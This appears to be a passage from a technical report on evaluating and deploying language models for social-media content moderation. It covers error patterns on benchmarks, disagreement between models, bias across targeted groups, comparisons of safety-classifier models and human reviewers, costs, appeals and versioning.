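Precision on the safe-or-unsafe decision is 0.77 and recall is 0.89. Neither figure counts the 29 confusions between unsafe categories as mistakes. Of the 30 threats, for example, the model called only six safe, but it labelled just 16 as threats.

A wrong flag usually calls for an exception or a narrower scope list. Someone should read the 24 safe posts in the "rude" column. If most of them resemble the complaint about the train, the exception for exasperation is missing or too weak. The 12 errors in the "sexual" column may come from a scope item that is too broad, like the one about sports bras.

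Misses need the opposite fix. If the six missed threats are all phrased as jokes, for example, the exception for dark humour is too broad. A general warning against over-flagging would be a poor fix for the 40 wrong flags, because it would probably add to the 17 misses.

When the model confuses two labels, the prompt needs a sentence about the border between them. Here the model labelled 17 sexual posts as porn but only one porn post as sexual, so its threshold for porn is lower than the annotators'. A sentence such as "a sex act hidden by a sticker is sexual, not porn" could raise it. If the mistakes were equally common in both directions, the definitions probably wouldn't distinguish the labels well enough, and merging the labels might be better.

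### Where ModerationBench's models disagree

Majumdar and colleagues also compared models with each other in this way. With the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 had an AC1 of 0.78 on the moderated posts. Chance agreement for eleven labels is at most 9 percent under Gwet's formula, so the two models must have disagreed on roughly 20 percent of these posts, although both had an F1 of 0.92 on them.

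Many of the disagreements followed a pattern. Qwen often chose "porn" where Gemma chose "sexual" or "figurative", and "safe" where Gemma chose "rude". Gemini 3.5 also chose "porn" for posts that Gemma had labelled "sexual" or "figurative", and it chose "rude" for many that Gemma had labelled intolerant or threatening. The disagreement between "rude" and "safe" matters most, because it determines whether the post gets a label at all.

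Changing the prompt can move these borders about as much as changing the model. When typical examples replaced the detailed written policy, Gemma gave 82.4 percent of the moderated posts the same label as before. Of the posts it had labelled porn, it relabelled 31 as figurative and nine as sexual. It changed another 27 posts from safe to unsafe, though the annotators had labelled 22 of those safe. The newly flagged posts included mild profanity such as "Performative horseshit".

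Models can agree with each other and still be wrong. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English test cases for hate speech detection. All four were wrong on 26 cases, compared with about three expected if their mistakes were independent. In 24 of the 26, the text abused an individual or a target without protected status, as in "You are human garbage". The models labelled these cases as hate speech, but HateCheck's definition covers only attacks on protected groups.

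When unrelated models make the same mistake, the policy probably uses a word more narrowly than most people do, or the reference label is wrong. If the policy's wording is the cause, the prompt should state the difference. Models often confuse offensive posts with hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), a study of tweets in several languages, found that of the 0.5 percent of posts that detection models scored as most hateful, 38 percent were offensive but attacked no protected group. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separates uncivil from intolerant speech in memes, much as Bluesky separates "rude" from "intolerant". With both labels available, a model that mistakes an insult for hate at least flags a post that needs a label.

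### One slogan, two rules

One of the disputed posts reads: "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma labelled it a threat, citing the rule against promoting, glorifying or inciting violence. Qwen labelled it safe, describing it as a general political opinion rather than a specific threat. It cited the passage that allows "vigorous debate, political criticism, and commentary on ideas" and another that allows harsh but substantive criticism.

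The position of these passages in the prompt helps explain the dispute. The passage on vigorous debate is a note under "intolerant", and the passage on harsh criticism is a note under "rude". The note under "threat" exempts only hyperbole, dark humour and fiction without threatening intent. Qwen's justification therefore relied on exceptions to two other labels. A person might use the same reasoning, since it's unclear from the prompt whether an exception to one label applies to the rest.

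Qwen is sometimes the stricter of the two. Another post attacked a government body over its history of war and regime change and added "Kill it with fire!" Qwen labelled it a threat, while Gemma labelled it safe, citing the same passage on vigorous debate. The prompt needs a sentence under "threat" on whether political slogans in favour of violence count, and only the platform can decide that.

### Rules cited after the decision

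These citations come from the study described earlier, in which each model never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. Forty percent of the rules were cited by neither Gemma nor Qwen. For the closed models, Gemini and GPT-5.6, the figure was 37 percent.

Majumdar and colleagues ranked the rules by how often each model cited them and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For Gemma and Qwen, the correlation was 0.82 on posts where they chose the same label and 0.58 on posts where they chose different ones. For Gemma and Gemini, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed over whether a post was rude or safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it.

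The correlations would probably fall in much the same way even if the cited rules had played no part in the models' decisions, so they are not good evidence that the models disagree because they rely on different rules. The researchers asked for supporting passages only after the models had chosen their labels, and told them not to describe their reasoning or any alternatives they had considered. A model that has just answered "porn" will tend to quote the definition of porn, whatever led to the answer, so models that choose different labels will almost always quote different passages.

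Explanations also readily repeat wording from the prompt. When Chance and Chang added their definitions of reclaimed and derogatory slurs, the models' explanations used many words from those definitions. "Reclamatory", which had not been a characteristic word of any explanation before, became the most characteristic word in the models' reasons for calling a use of the n-word derogatory.

Deleting a rule, as in the stability tests above, gives better evidence. For the slogan, that means deleting the passage on vigorous debate and checking whether Qwen still answers "safe". The citations help in choosing which passage to delete first.

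### When people can't agree which model is right

Two of the study's authors reviewed the posts on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed. For each post, they independently chose which model made the better decision and which gave the better supporting quotations, with "both" and "neither" also allowed as answers. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.27 for decisions and 0.25 for quotations.

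The extra options make the disagreement look slightly worse than it is. For example, Gemma labelled a crude insult about Christ intolerant and Qwen labelled it rude. One author preferred Gemma's decision and the other chose "both", which counts as a disagreement even though neither thought Gemma was wrong.

The results also vary widely by type of dispute. Where Gemma chose "sexual" and Qwen chose "porn", the authors preferred Gemma's decision 89 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for "figurative" against "porn". For "rude" against "safe", the two authors gave the same answer in only 40 percent of cases, not far above the 25 percent expected if each had picked one of the four answers at random.

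It seems fair to call most of Qwen's "porn" labels in the first group errors and to fix the definition. Disagreements between "rude" and "safe" are harder to call errors, and tuning the prompt to match the reference label may only reproduce the taste of whoever settled the case.

To tell whether the model or the reference label is wrong, a platform can have two people review each mismatch without telling them which label came from the model. If both reject the model's label, the model made an error. If both reject the reference label, the reference needs correcting. If the reviewers disagree, the platform should count the post separately and have the policy team decide what the rule means. The reviewers should also check a sample of posts on which the model and the reference agree, because correcting the reference only where they differ can raise the model's score but never lower it.

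### Finding the rules and combining them

Even where the policy is clear, a model can recognise what is in a post and still apply the rules wrongly. RuleSafe-VL, the benchmark that Lu and colleagues published in May 2026, tests the steps separately. They took public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, and broke them into 93 single conditions. They then recorded 92 relations between those conditions, of four types:

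- override: an exception for raising awareness cancels a ban
- threshold shift: a condition makes another rule stricter or more lenient, for instance by allowing a picture behind a warning
- gating: a ban applies only if the post celebrates the violence
- independent: two rules apply separately

The table gives the best score that any of the ten models got on each test, and the average score of two human experts on 450 of the cases. Every row except the last uses macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

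| What the model has to work out | Best model | Score | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conditions a post meets | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| How the conditions affect each other | Gemini 3.1 | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Whether there is enough information to decide | Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| The outcome once the missing fact is supplied | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1 | 91.5 |
| The right outcome for every version of a case | Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.4% | 84.2% |

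The last row is the most worrying for a moderator. Each case had versions with different audiences or purposes, for example a general audience or children, or no stated purpose or a medical one. The models often got one version right and another wrong, so they weren't reliably changing their decision when the context required it.

Safety training didn't solve this. LLaVAGuard-7B, a specialised safety model, scored highest on conditions about what a post contains (83.7), but only 35.9 on conditions about its purpose. It also identified none of the override relations. A model like this could recognise a wound in a photograph but miss that the post teaches first aid.

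Many of the errors were needless restrictions. InternVL3.5-8B correctly classified 99.5 percent of the versions that broke the rules but only 22.4 percent of those that complied. When the stated purpose was public safety, it was right 7 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was more balanced, correctly classifying 71 percent of the violating versions and 63 percent of the compliant ones.

Gemini 3.1 identified only 4 to 13 percent of the cases that lacked a decisive fact, depending on the policy area, and treated the rest as decidable. InternVL identified 88 to 94 percent of them, but it also wrongly classified more than half of the decidable cases as missing information. The small Qwen3-VL-4B scored highest on this test because it was less biased towards either answer.

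Lu and colleagues tried to reduce these errors on the test for missing information by giving the model the separate conditions and how they relate, along with the policy. GPT-5.4's score fell by 3.8 points and the largest gain was 5.5, so laying out the rules more clearly may help a little, but not reliably.

The test of relations uses only 24 policy statements, so the gap between Gemini's 64.8 and Claude's 63.4 means very little. By design, 58 percent of the benchmark's cases lack a decisive fact, presumably a far higher share than in ordinary traffic. The frontier models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

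### Errors that need both the picture and the text

Some posts are harmful only because of the way text and image combine. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025) gives a well-known example from research on the Hateful Memes dataset. "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult above a picture of a skunk. The dataset also contains "benign confounders", near-copies of hateful memes in which a different picture or text makes them harmless. A model that uses only the text or only the image will misjudge one of the memes in such a pair.

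ModerationBench is a weak test of whether a model can detect harm that comes only from the combination of text and image. Its annotators asked whether the text or the image met a definition by itself, so they may have labelled such posts safe.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 500 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset and studied their stated reasons. The models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are old and small, so the kinds of mistake are more informative than their frequency. One kind was literal reading. All four models said that a meme mocking a child with cancer was harmless, because they took it as an ordinary joke and missed who it was about.

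In other cases, the label was right but the evidence was wrong. LLaVA-7B correctly called a misogynistic meme hateful but cited a phrase that wasn't in it. GPT-4o mini flagged a racist meme because of its harmless opening and ignored the line about a shooting range. A confusion matrix counts both answers as correct, so finding such cases requires reading some explanations of correct decisions too.

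Adding examples to the prompt sometimes made the answers worse. LLaVA recognised Nazi soldiers in one meme when the prompt had no examples. With three examples, none of them a historical image of this kind, it described the same picture as an old black-and-white photograph of people and called it non-hateful.

A platform can make benign confounders from its own test posts. For the photograph of healed scars with a caption about recovery, one variant keeps the photograph but has a caption that encourages others to self-harm. Another keeps the original caption but replaces the photograph with a sunset. The correct labels for the original and the two variants are safe, self-harm and safe. If the model answers "self-harm" whenever the scars are visible, the caption isn't affecting its decision, and better wording won't make the exception for recovery work.

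### Errors by target, dialect and language

Majumdar and colleagues did not test whether mistakes affect some people more than others. They point out that a disparity can affect the people who write posts or the people those posts attack, and that it can come from the model, the policy or the example decisions.

A simple comparison of error rates between groups can mislead, because the posts about each group differ. Wang and Song avoided this problem by using 421 HateCheck templates that exist in seven versions, identical except for the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Of these templates, 325 are hateful. For each group, they calculated

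excess misses = miss rate for the group − average miss rate for the other six groups

All four models scored well overall, with balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10 percent, compared with an average of 1.5 percent for the same sentences about other groups. This gap between miss rates was 8.3 percentage points for Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two of the sentences about women.

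The models' reasons changed with the group named in the sentence. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but treated the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. One could defend either reading, but not applying different readings to different groups. Hy4's explanations showed this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women but caught versions about other groups.

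Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, lowered the excess for women from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 points for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant. Wang and Song correctly conclude that the definition doesn't eliminate the excess, although their confidence intervals are consistent with a reduction of about four points.

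The definition also raised Hy4's excess misses for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4's explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. An easy way to test whether the omission caused the increase is to add immigrants and run the sentences again. The Bluesky guidelines' list of protected characteristics also omits immigration status, although the words "such as" leave the list open.

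GLM wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about any other group. When the groups were compared on identical templates, the excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Most of the wrong flags (8 of 13) were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The gap therefore came mainly from the kind of sentence, and the fix belongs in the rule on slurs.

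These four models come from Chinese companies, and the sentences are short English templates, while real posts are messier. But the method works with any model. A platform can take a few hundred of its own labelled posts, swap the group mentioned in each one, and count how often the model's label changes.

Moderation systems still often misjudge reclaimed slurs, which is a serious problem for the people who use them. In Chance and Chang's test, agreement (kappa) between each system and annotators from the communities concerned ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and for the n-word it was negative for nearly every system. The safety model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use. Adding a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 for recognising such language from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average violation score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also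 by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the statement may have let some real attacks through.

The evidence on dialect is mostly about older software. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard American English. With a gap like this, a platform that applies one threshold to everyone will remove more posts by speakers of the dialect. A language model with a written policy may not have the same gap.

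*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that moderation systems recognise harm by the form of words, and that this causes them both to over-flag dialects and to miss harm in less common languages. Its experiments found this reliance on form in five systems, including two current multilingual safety models, but didn't test whether it causes both problems. Even so, the paper sensibly advises checking whether a remedy for one problem makes the other worse.

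Meta's employees have complained about moderation in languages other than English, and published tests also find uneven results. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, tested seven general-purpose models on memes made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. Even the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed very differently across languages. Writing the prompt in the meme's language made little difference to Gemini and helped some weaker models, but it made GPT-4o mini worse on average when the prompt had no examples. In that setup, GPT-4o mini tended to flag slang and aggressive words in harmless or sarcastic memes.

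Machine translation of the captions also lowered performance. However, the researchers did not translate the text inside the pictures, so the models sometimes had to combine two languages. A system that translates everything might do better.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own dataset with its own labels. Hateful memes made up 13 percent of the Arabic set and 58 percent of the German one, which had only 179 memes. A lower score in one language could come from the model, from rarer violations or from labels based on a different idea of hate. A platform can reduce this ambiguity by having native speakers label posts in every language under a single policy. It should then compare the share of safe posts wrongly flagged and the share of violations missed. Unlike precision and F1, these rates don't depend directly on how common violations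 are.

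## Choosing a model and putting it into service

A platform can use its prompt and a set of labelled posts to compare models as well as prompt wordings. The main choice is between a large general-purpose model and a smaller one already trained to classify harmful content. The smaller model costs less to run, but on Bluesky posts its special training didn't make up for its size.

### Safety models on Bluesky posts

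Majumdar and colleagues tested two safety models on ModerationBench. Llama Guard 4, from Meta, has 12 billion parameters and screens conversations with AI systems for unsafe requests and answers. Meta trained it on a fixed list of harm categories, but an operator can substitute others, so the researchers tested it once with Meta's list and once with Bluesky's policy. Shieldstral, from Mistral, has 3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it to work with whatever policy it receives.

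The table compares each with a general model from the same family. The counts for random posts follow from the published rates.

| Model | Violations caught, of 24 random | Safe random posts wrongly flagged | F1, random | F1, near-moderated | F1, moderated | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 10 | 104 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 12 | 62 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 4.5% |
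| Llama 4 | 20 | 46 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | 23 | 315 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 7.3% |
| Mistral | 21 | 75 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.6% |

With its own categories, Llama Guard missed more than half of the random violations and flagged 15 percent of the organisations' harmless posts. All of its scores improved when it was given Bluesky's policy, so the prompt had some effect. But it still classified many targeted insults, graphic images and nude pictures as safe, although the policy has a label for each.

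Shieldstral missed only one violation, but at its default threshold it flagged far too many safe posts. Its developers, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), conclude in *Shieldstral* that a small model that adapts to a policy can match or beat much larger ones with fixed categories. ModerationBench partly supports this, since Shieldstral beat Llama Guard, which has four times as many parameters, on both harm-rich subsets. Shieldstral lost to a general model, but that result doesn't test the claim about models with fixed categories.

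Differences in model size complicate these results. Majumdar and colleagues call Mistral the base model of Shieldstral, but the Mistral model they list has 24 billion parameters, eight times as many as Shieldstral. Llama 4 is also much larger than Llama Guard. A platform choosing among these five options can still use the scores, but they don't show that safety training itself made the models worse.

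### Where training helps

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard allows a fairer comparison, because OpenAI also tested the general models from which it made the two safeguard models. These are the F1 scores from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025):

| Test set | Size of model | Before safeguard training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | 20b | 78.7% | 82.9% |
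| | 120b | 80.4% | 82.9% |
| ToxicChat | 20b | 75.9% | 79.9% |
| | 120b | 76.7% | 79.3% |

Training raised F1 by about 2.5 points for the 120b model and 4 for the 20b model. These gains were much smaller than the 11 to 14 points in accuracy gained on OpenAI's test with several policies at once. After training, the 20b model did as well as the 120b one, so there is little reason to pay for the larger model on tasks like these. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model, scored 82.8 percent on the 2022 set and 81.3 percent on ToxicChat, while gpt-5-thinking scored 79.8 and 81.0 percent.

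OpenAI built the 2022 set and used its own policies for the test, which probably suits models trained on its experts' judgements. On ToxicChat, which consists of requests to a chatbot, gpt-5-thinking did slightly better than both safeguard models. All the material was text, and the safeguard models can't read images, so they could judge only part of many Bluesky posts.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from a written policy. OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach mainly for new or changing harms, subtle rules, platforms with too few examples to train a classifier, and cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

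In 2024, Willner and Chakrabarti objected that policy prompts were slow and expensive. They then built a small model at a company called Zentropi to address both problems. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to read a policy and a text and answer with a single token, 1 or 0. The model takes less than 200 milliseconds to answer on one A100 processor.

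Their training method shows the model the same text with different correct answers under different policies. For example, the right answer for "my landlord is a parasite" is 1 under a policy that forbids all insults and 0 under one that forbids only threats. A model that has only learned that insults are bad will get one of these wrong, so the model has to use the policy text. The team wrote five versions of each policy, from permissive to strict, and made more variants of some by removing single definitions. They kept some policies and texts out of training for the final test.

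| F1 | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, own test | 91% | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| Hate speech, Ethos benchmark | 84% | 84% | 74% | 82% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% | 49% | – |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% | 64% | 85% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% | 50% | 52% |

The gap between CoPE and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of about the same size, is good evidence that training helps small models. The comparison with GPT-4o is weaker. CoPE's lead disappeared on Ethos, a public benchmark from outside the company, where even Llama Guard 3 came within a point. In the internal tests, a GPT-4-based tool produced most of the labels. The team had it apply two wordings of each policy, reviewed only the texts on which the answers differed, and rewrote the policy until the answers nearly always matched. The resulting policies are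 clearer than most platforms' rules, and CoPE had learned from labels made in the same way. (A platform can borrow the procedure to find vague sentences in its own policy.)

*SAFEVISION* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains for images. Its model also follows a policy in the prompt, and it reached 92.0 and 91.3 percent accuracy on two image collections, beating GPT-4o by 8.6 and 15.5 percent while running over 16 times faster. However, the first collection includes a harmful image only if four vision-language models all agreed on its category, which removes many hard cases. One of the four was also a base model for SafeVision. People labelled the second collection, but more than three-quarters of its 2,863 images are AI-generated.

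### Training with few labels

Getting expert labels is the main obstacle to training. At Meta, according to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred posts, and expert reviewers then need a couple of months of preparation before they produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

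Liu and colleagues reduced the number needed by using reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts a model to reproduce the correct label for each post. In their method, the model instead writes several answers to the same post, each answer receives a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. The size of the adjustment depends on an answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

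Suppose a model answers eight times for the same post and is right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the post provides no training signal.

In one study, training on 677 posts gave an F1 of 0.87, while training on only the 61 posts where the untrained model's repeated answers disagreed gave 0.88. A platform can find such posts before anyone labels them by running the model several times and looking for changed answers, then focus its experts' time on them. Across three tasks, reinforcement learning on a few hundred posts often matched ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands.

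Rewarding only the final label caused the shrinking explanations described earlier. Liu and colleagues added rewards for correct format, suitable length and sound reasoning, using another language model or human notes to judge the reasoning. On one task, F1 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model rose from 0.49 to 0.61, though the confidence intervals overlap. The same model scored 0.88 on that task after training on only the 61 posts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Results are therefore safer to compare within each experiment than between experiments.

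### Why the tests disagree

Much of the conflict comes from differences in how common violations are in the test data. With the same policy and threshold, Shieldstral's F1 was 0.91 on moderated posts and 0.13 on random ones. CoPE's score could fall similarly. Its precision on hate speech was 89 percent and its recall 93 percent. If half of those texts were violations, it wrongly flagged about 11 percent of the rest. Its precision would be about 17 percent and its F1 about 0.28 at that rate on traffic with 2.4 percent violations.

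The studies also compared trained models with different general models. Several developers used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, while Majumdar and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026. Every favourable result for a trained model in this section comes from the organisation that trained it. These developers may have tested carefully, but they chose the policies and the data. Outside testers may use a model in a way that doesn't suit it, as probably happened with Shieldstral, whose threshold wasn't tuned.

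A platform with image posts and changing rules should therefore start with a strong general model. A small policy-reading model is worth testing for text rules that apply to a very large number of posts, and so is a dedicated classifier for a stable rule with plenty of labeled posts. The platform should run these tests on a random sample of its own posts and use separate posts to choose the threshold.

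### Models and professional reviewers

Human moderators are the alternative to any of these models. Zefr, a company that classifies videos for advertisers, compared the two on accuracy and cost. Its study, *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025), used 1,500 videos in a dozen languages. The categories were drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content, which some advertisers must avoid. Models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a video showed alcohol, and a program combined the answers.

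| | Cost for 1,500 videos | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | $25 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | $459 | 0.86 |
| Human reviewers | $974 | 0.98 |

Human reviewers cost about 65 cents per video, and the cheapest good model cost about 2 cents. The models often made mistakes that few people would make. All six put a Japanese video about caffeine addiction in the drugs category, and two did the same with a lawn-care video titled "grass dealer".

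The human score is probably too high, because the reference labels were the reviewers' own decisions, with only a sample checked by a senior colleague. If a video was unclear, the reviewer's reading counted as right unless the colleague overruled it, and a model that read the video differently was marked wrong. A fairer test would score a second, independent group of reviewers against the same labels. The models are also old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

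Levi and colleagues suggest letting a model filter the videos and having people check those it flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.84, would have flagged about 960 of the 1,500 videos. Paying reviewers for only those would have cut the total cost by 30 percent, to about $680. The saving is modest because more than half of the videos belonged to a risky category. Reviewers would have far less to check on ordinary posts.

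### A day with a million posts

A hypothetical platform receives a million posts a day, 2.4 percent of them unsafe. Its model has a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, the same as Gemini 3.5 had on random Bluesky posts. The following figures are this report's own calculations.

| | Posts per day |
|---|---|
| Unsafe posts | 24,000 |
| Caught | about 16,000 |
| Missed | about 8,000 |
| Safe posts wrongly flagged | about 13,000 |
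| All flagged posts | about 29,000 |

Because the recall estimate is based on only 24 violations, the true number missed could plausibly be from 4,000 to 13,000. At the price Majumdar and colleagues paid, about a cent per post, the model would cost around $10,000 a day.

Filtering content before it reaches the model can reduce the computing required. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select the material that Safety Reasoner then examines. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 percent of all computing in some of OpenAI's recent launches.

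The filter needs high recall, because any violation it misses never reaches the larger model. Its precision matters much less. Shieldstral, one of the worst moderators on random posts, might therefore make a decent filter. It would pass on about 342,000 of the million posts and, with a recall of 0.96, about 23,000 of the 24,000 violations. If the larger model then caught 67 percent of those, the two would catch about 15,400, roughly 700 fewer than the larger model alone. The larger model's bill would fall to about $3,500, although running Shieldstral ten times per post would use up part of the saving. The recall of 0.96 was measured on only 24 violations, so the true figure could be as low as 0.80.

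A filter doesn't remove wrongful flags in the same proportion. Posts that the larger model wrongly flags tend to resemble real violations, so the filter will often flag them too, and many of the 13,000 wrongful flags would remain.

Human review can remove most of the harmless posts that the model flags. If reviewers judged nine in ten flagged posts correctly, they would release all but about 1,300 of the 13,000 harmless ones, raising precision from 0.55 to 0.92. But they would also release 1,600 real violations, lowering recall from 0.67 to 0.60. At 30 seconds per post, the work would take about 40 people, each reviewing for six hours a day. At Zefr's price per video, it would cost $19,000 a day, nearly twice as much as the model, though reviewing a short post should take less time than reviewing a minute of video.

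A platform that can't do this has to decide which flags to review first and what happens to a post while it waits. It makes sense to hide a suspected threat immediately, because a delay could be dangerous. A suspected insult can usually stay visible until someone reviews it. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner after the material has appeared, which avoids delaying the user but still lets the company step in.

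Reviewing flagged posts can't recover the 8,000 unsafe posts that weren't flagged. User reports will bring in some, but people report only what they happen to see and dislike. The platform should also have someone label a random sample of unflagged posts. In this example, about 0.8 percent of unflagged posts are unsafe, so labeling 1,000 a day would find around eight violations a day, or about 240 a month. That is enough for a useful estimate of recall and a collection of misses to learn from.

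### Appeals

If the platform hides the photograph posted with "two years today since I last hurt myself", an appeal may be the only way to correct the mistake. The notice should name the rule so that the person can explain why the exception for recovery applies. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal and be able to see the conversation around the post. Running the post through the same prompt again adds little, because at temperature zero the model will nearly always give the same answer.

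The share of successful appeals is a poor measure of accuracy. Many people with a good case won't appeal, some with a bad one will, and nobody appeals when the platform wrongly leaves their post up. Successful appeals are all wrongful removals, so a platform that adds only these to its test set will gradually favour prompts that flag less. It should also add violations from the random sample. Chakrabarti and colleagues plan to use appeals and moderators' corrections to improve CoPE, but they haven't yet tested this.

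### Keeping the system up to date

To investigate an appeal, the platform has to know what produced the decision. It should give every prompt a version number and store that number with each label, along with the exact model version, the settings, any retrieved examples and the model's full reply. Prompts are easy to edit, and without this record a small edit can alter thousands of decisions before anyone identifies it as the cause.

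Every change to the policy, prompt, answer format or model requires a new run on the test posts. If the policy has changed, people first have to relabel the affected posts. A new model needs the full set of tests even if the prompt stays the same, because its thresholds and sensitivity to wording may differ. This matters particularly with hosted models, which the provider can withdraw, whereas an open-weight model stays the same until the platform replaces it.

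The new version can then run alongside the old one on live posts for a day without affecting them. Suppose the two disagree about whether to flag 6,000 posts. Exactly one version is right about each of these, so people can find out which makes fewer mistakes by labelling only a sample of them. If the new version is right on 120 of 200, it makes about 1,200 fewer mistakes a day, with a plausible range of 400 to 2,000. Labelling 200 posts drawn at random from all traffic would reveal almost nothing about which is better, because the versions agree on more than 99 percent of posts.

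OpenAI often launches a model with a stricter policy, then adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks. A social network could do the same with a new rule, provided reviewers check the extra flags before the network removes any post. Majumdar and colleagues point out that it is still largely unknown how policy changes affect models' decisions on a live platform.

### Voting by past cases

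CaseLaw, the system that Lu and colleagues tested on RedNote posts, would remove the need to rewrite and retest prompts. A model called NoteCap first reduces a post to a few fields, including its topic, its main claim and the original phrases that might break a rule. An embedding model turns the fields into numbers, and a search finds the 16 most similar past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold and votes for its label only if the new post meets that threshold.

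For example, if seven of the 16 cases qualify, four labelled "medium risk" and three "safe", the post is labelled "medium risk". If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person. Reviewers can look up the cases that decided the vote, which are better evidence of why the post got its label than an explanation a model writes afterwards.

The table shows average precision over four risk levels, before and after the policy change described earlier.

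| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy in the prompt | 49.8% | 45.9% |
| Prompt with examples that kept their old labels | 64.9% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieved examples | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |

The written policy lost only four points, fewer than the other three alternatives, but it started far behind. The prompted model was a mid-sized Qwen 3.5, and a stronger one might have done better. The fine-tuned model's large drop suggests that nobody retrained it after the change. If so, part of CaseLaw's lead comes from new labels that the fine-tuned model didn't have.

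Lu and colleagues call the method training-free because a policy change requires no new training, but it does require new labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 cases, a fifth of the library, needed them. At 300 expert labels a week, roughly the pace Liu and colleagues describe at Meta, relabeling would take half a year, although RedNote had 20 moderators on the task and was presumably much faster. A platform could shorten the work by using a language model with the new policy to find the cases whose labels are most likely to change, and having people check those first.
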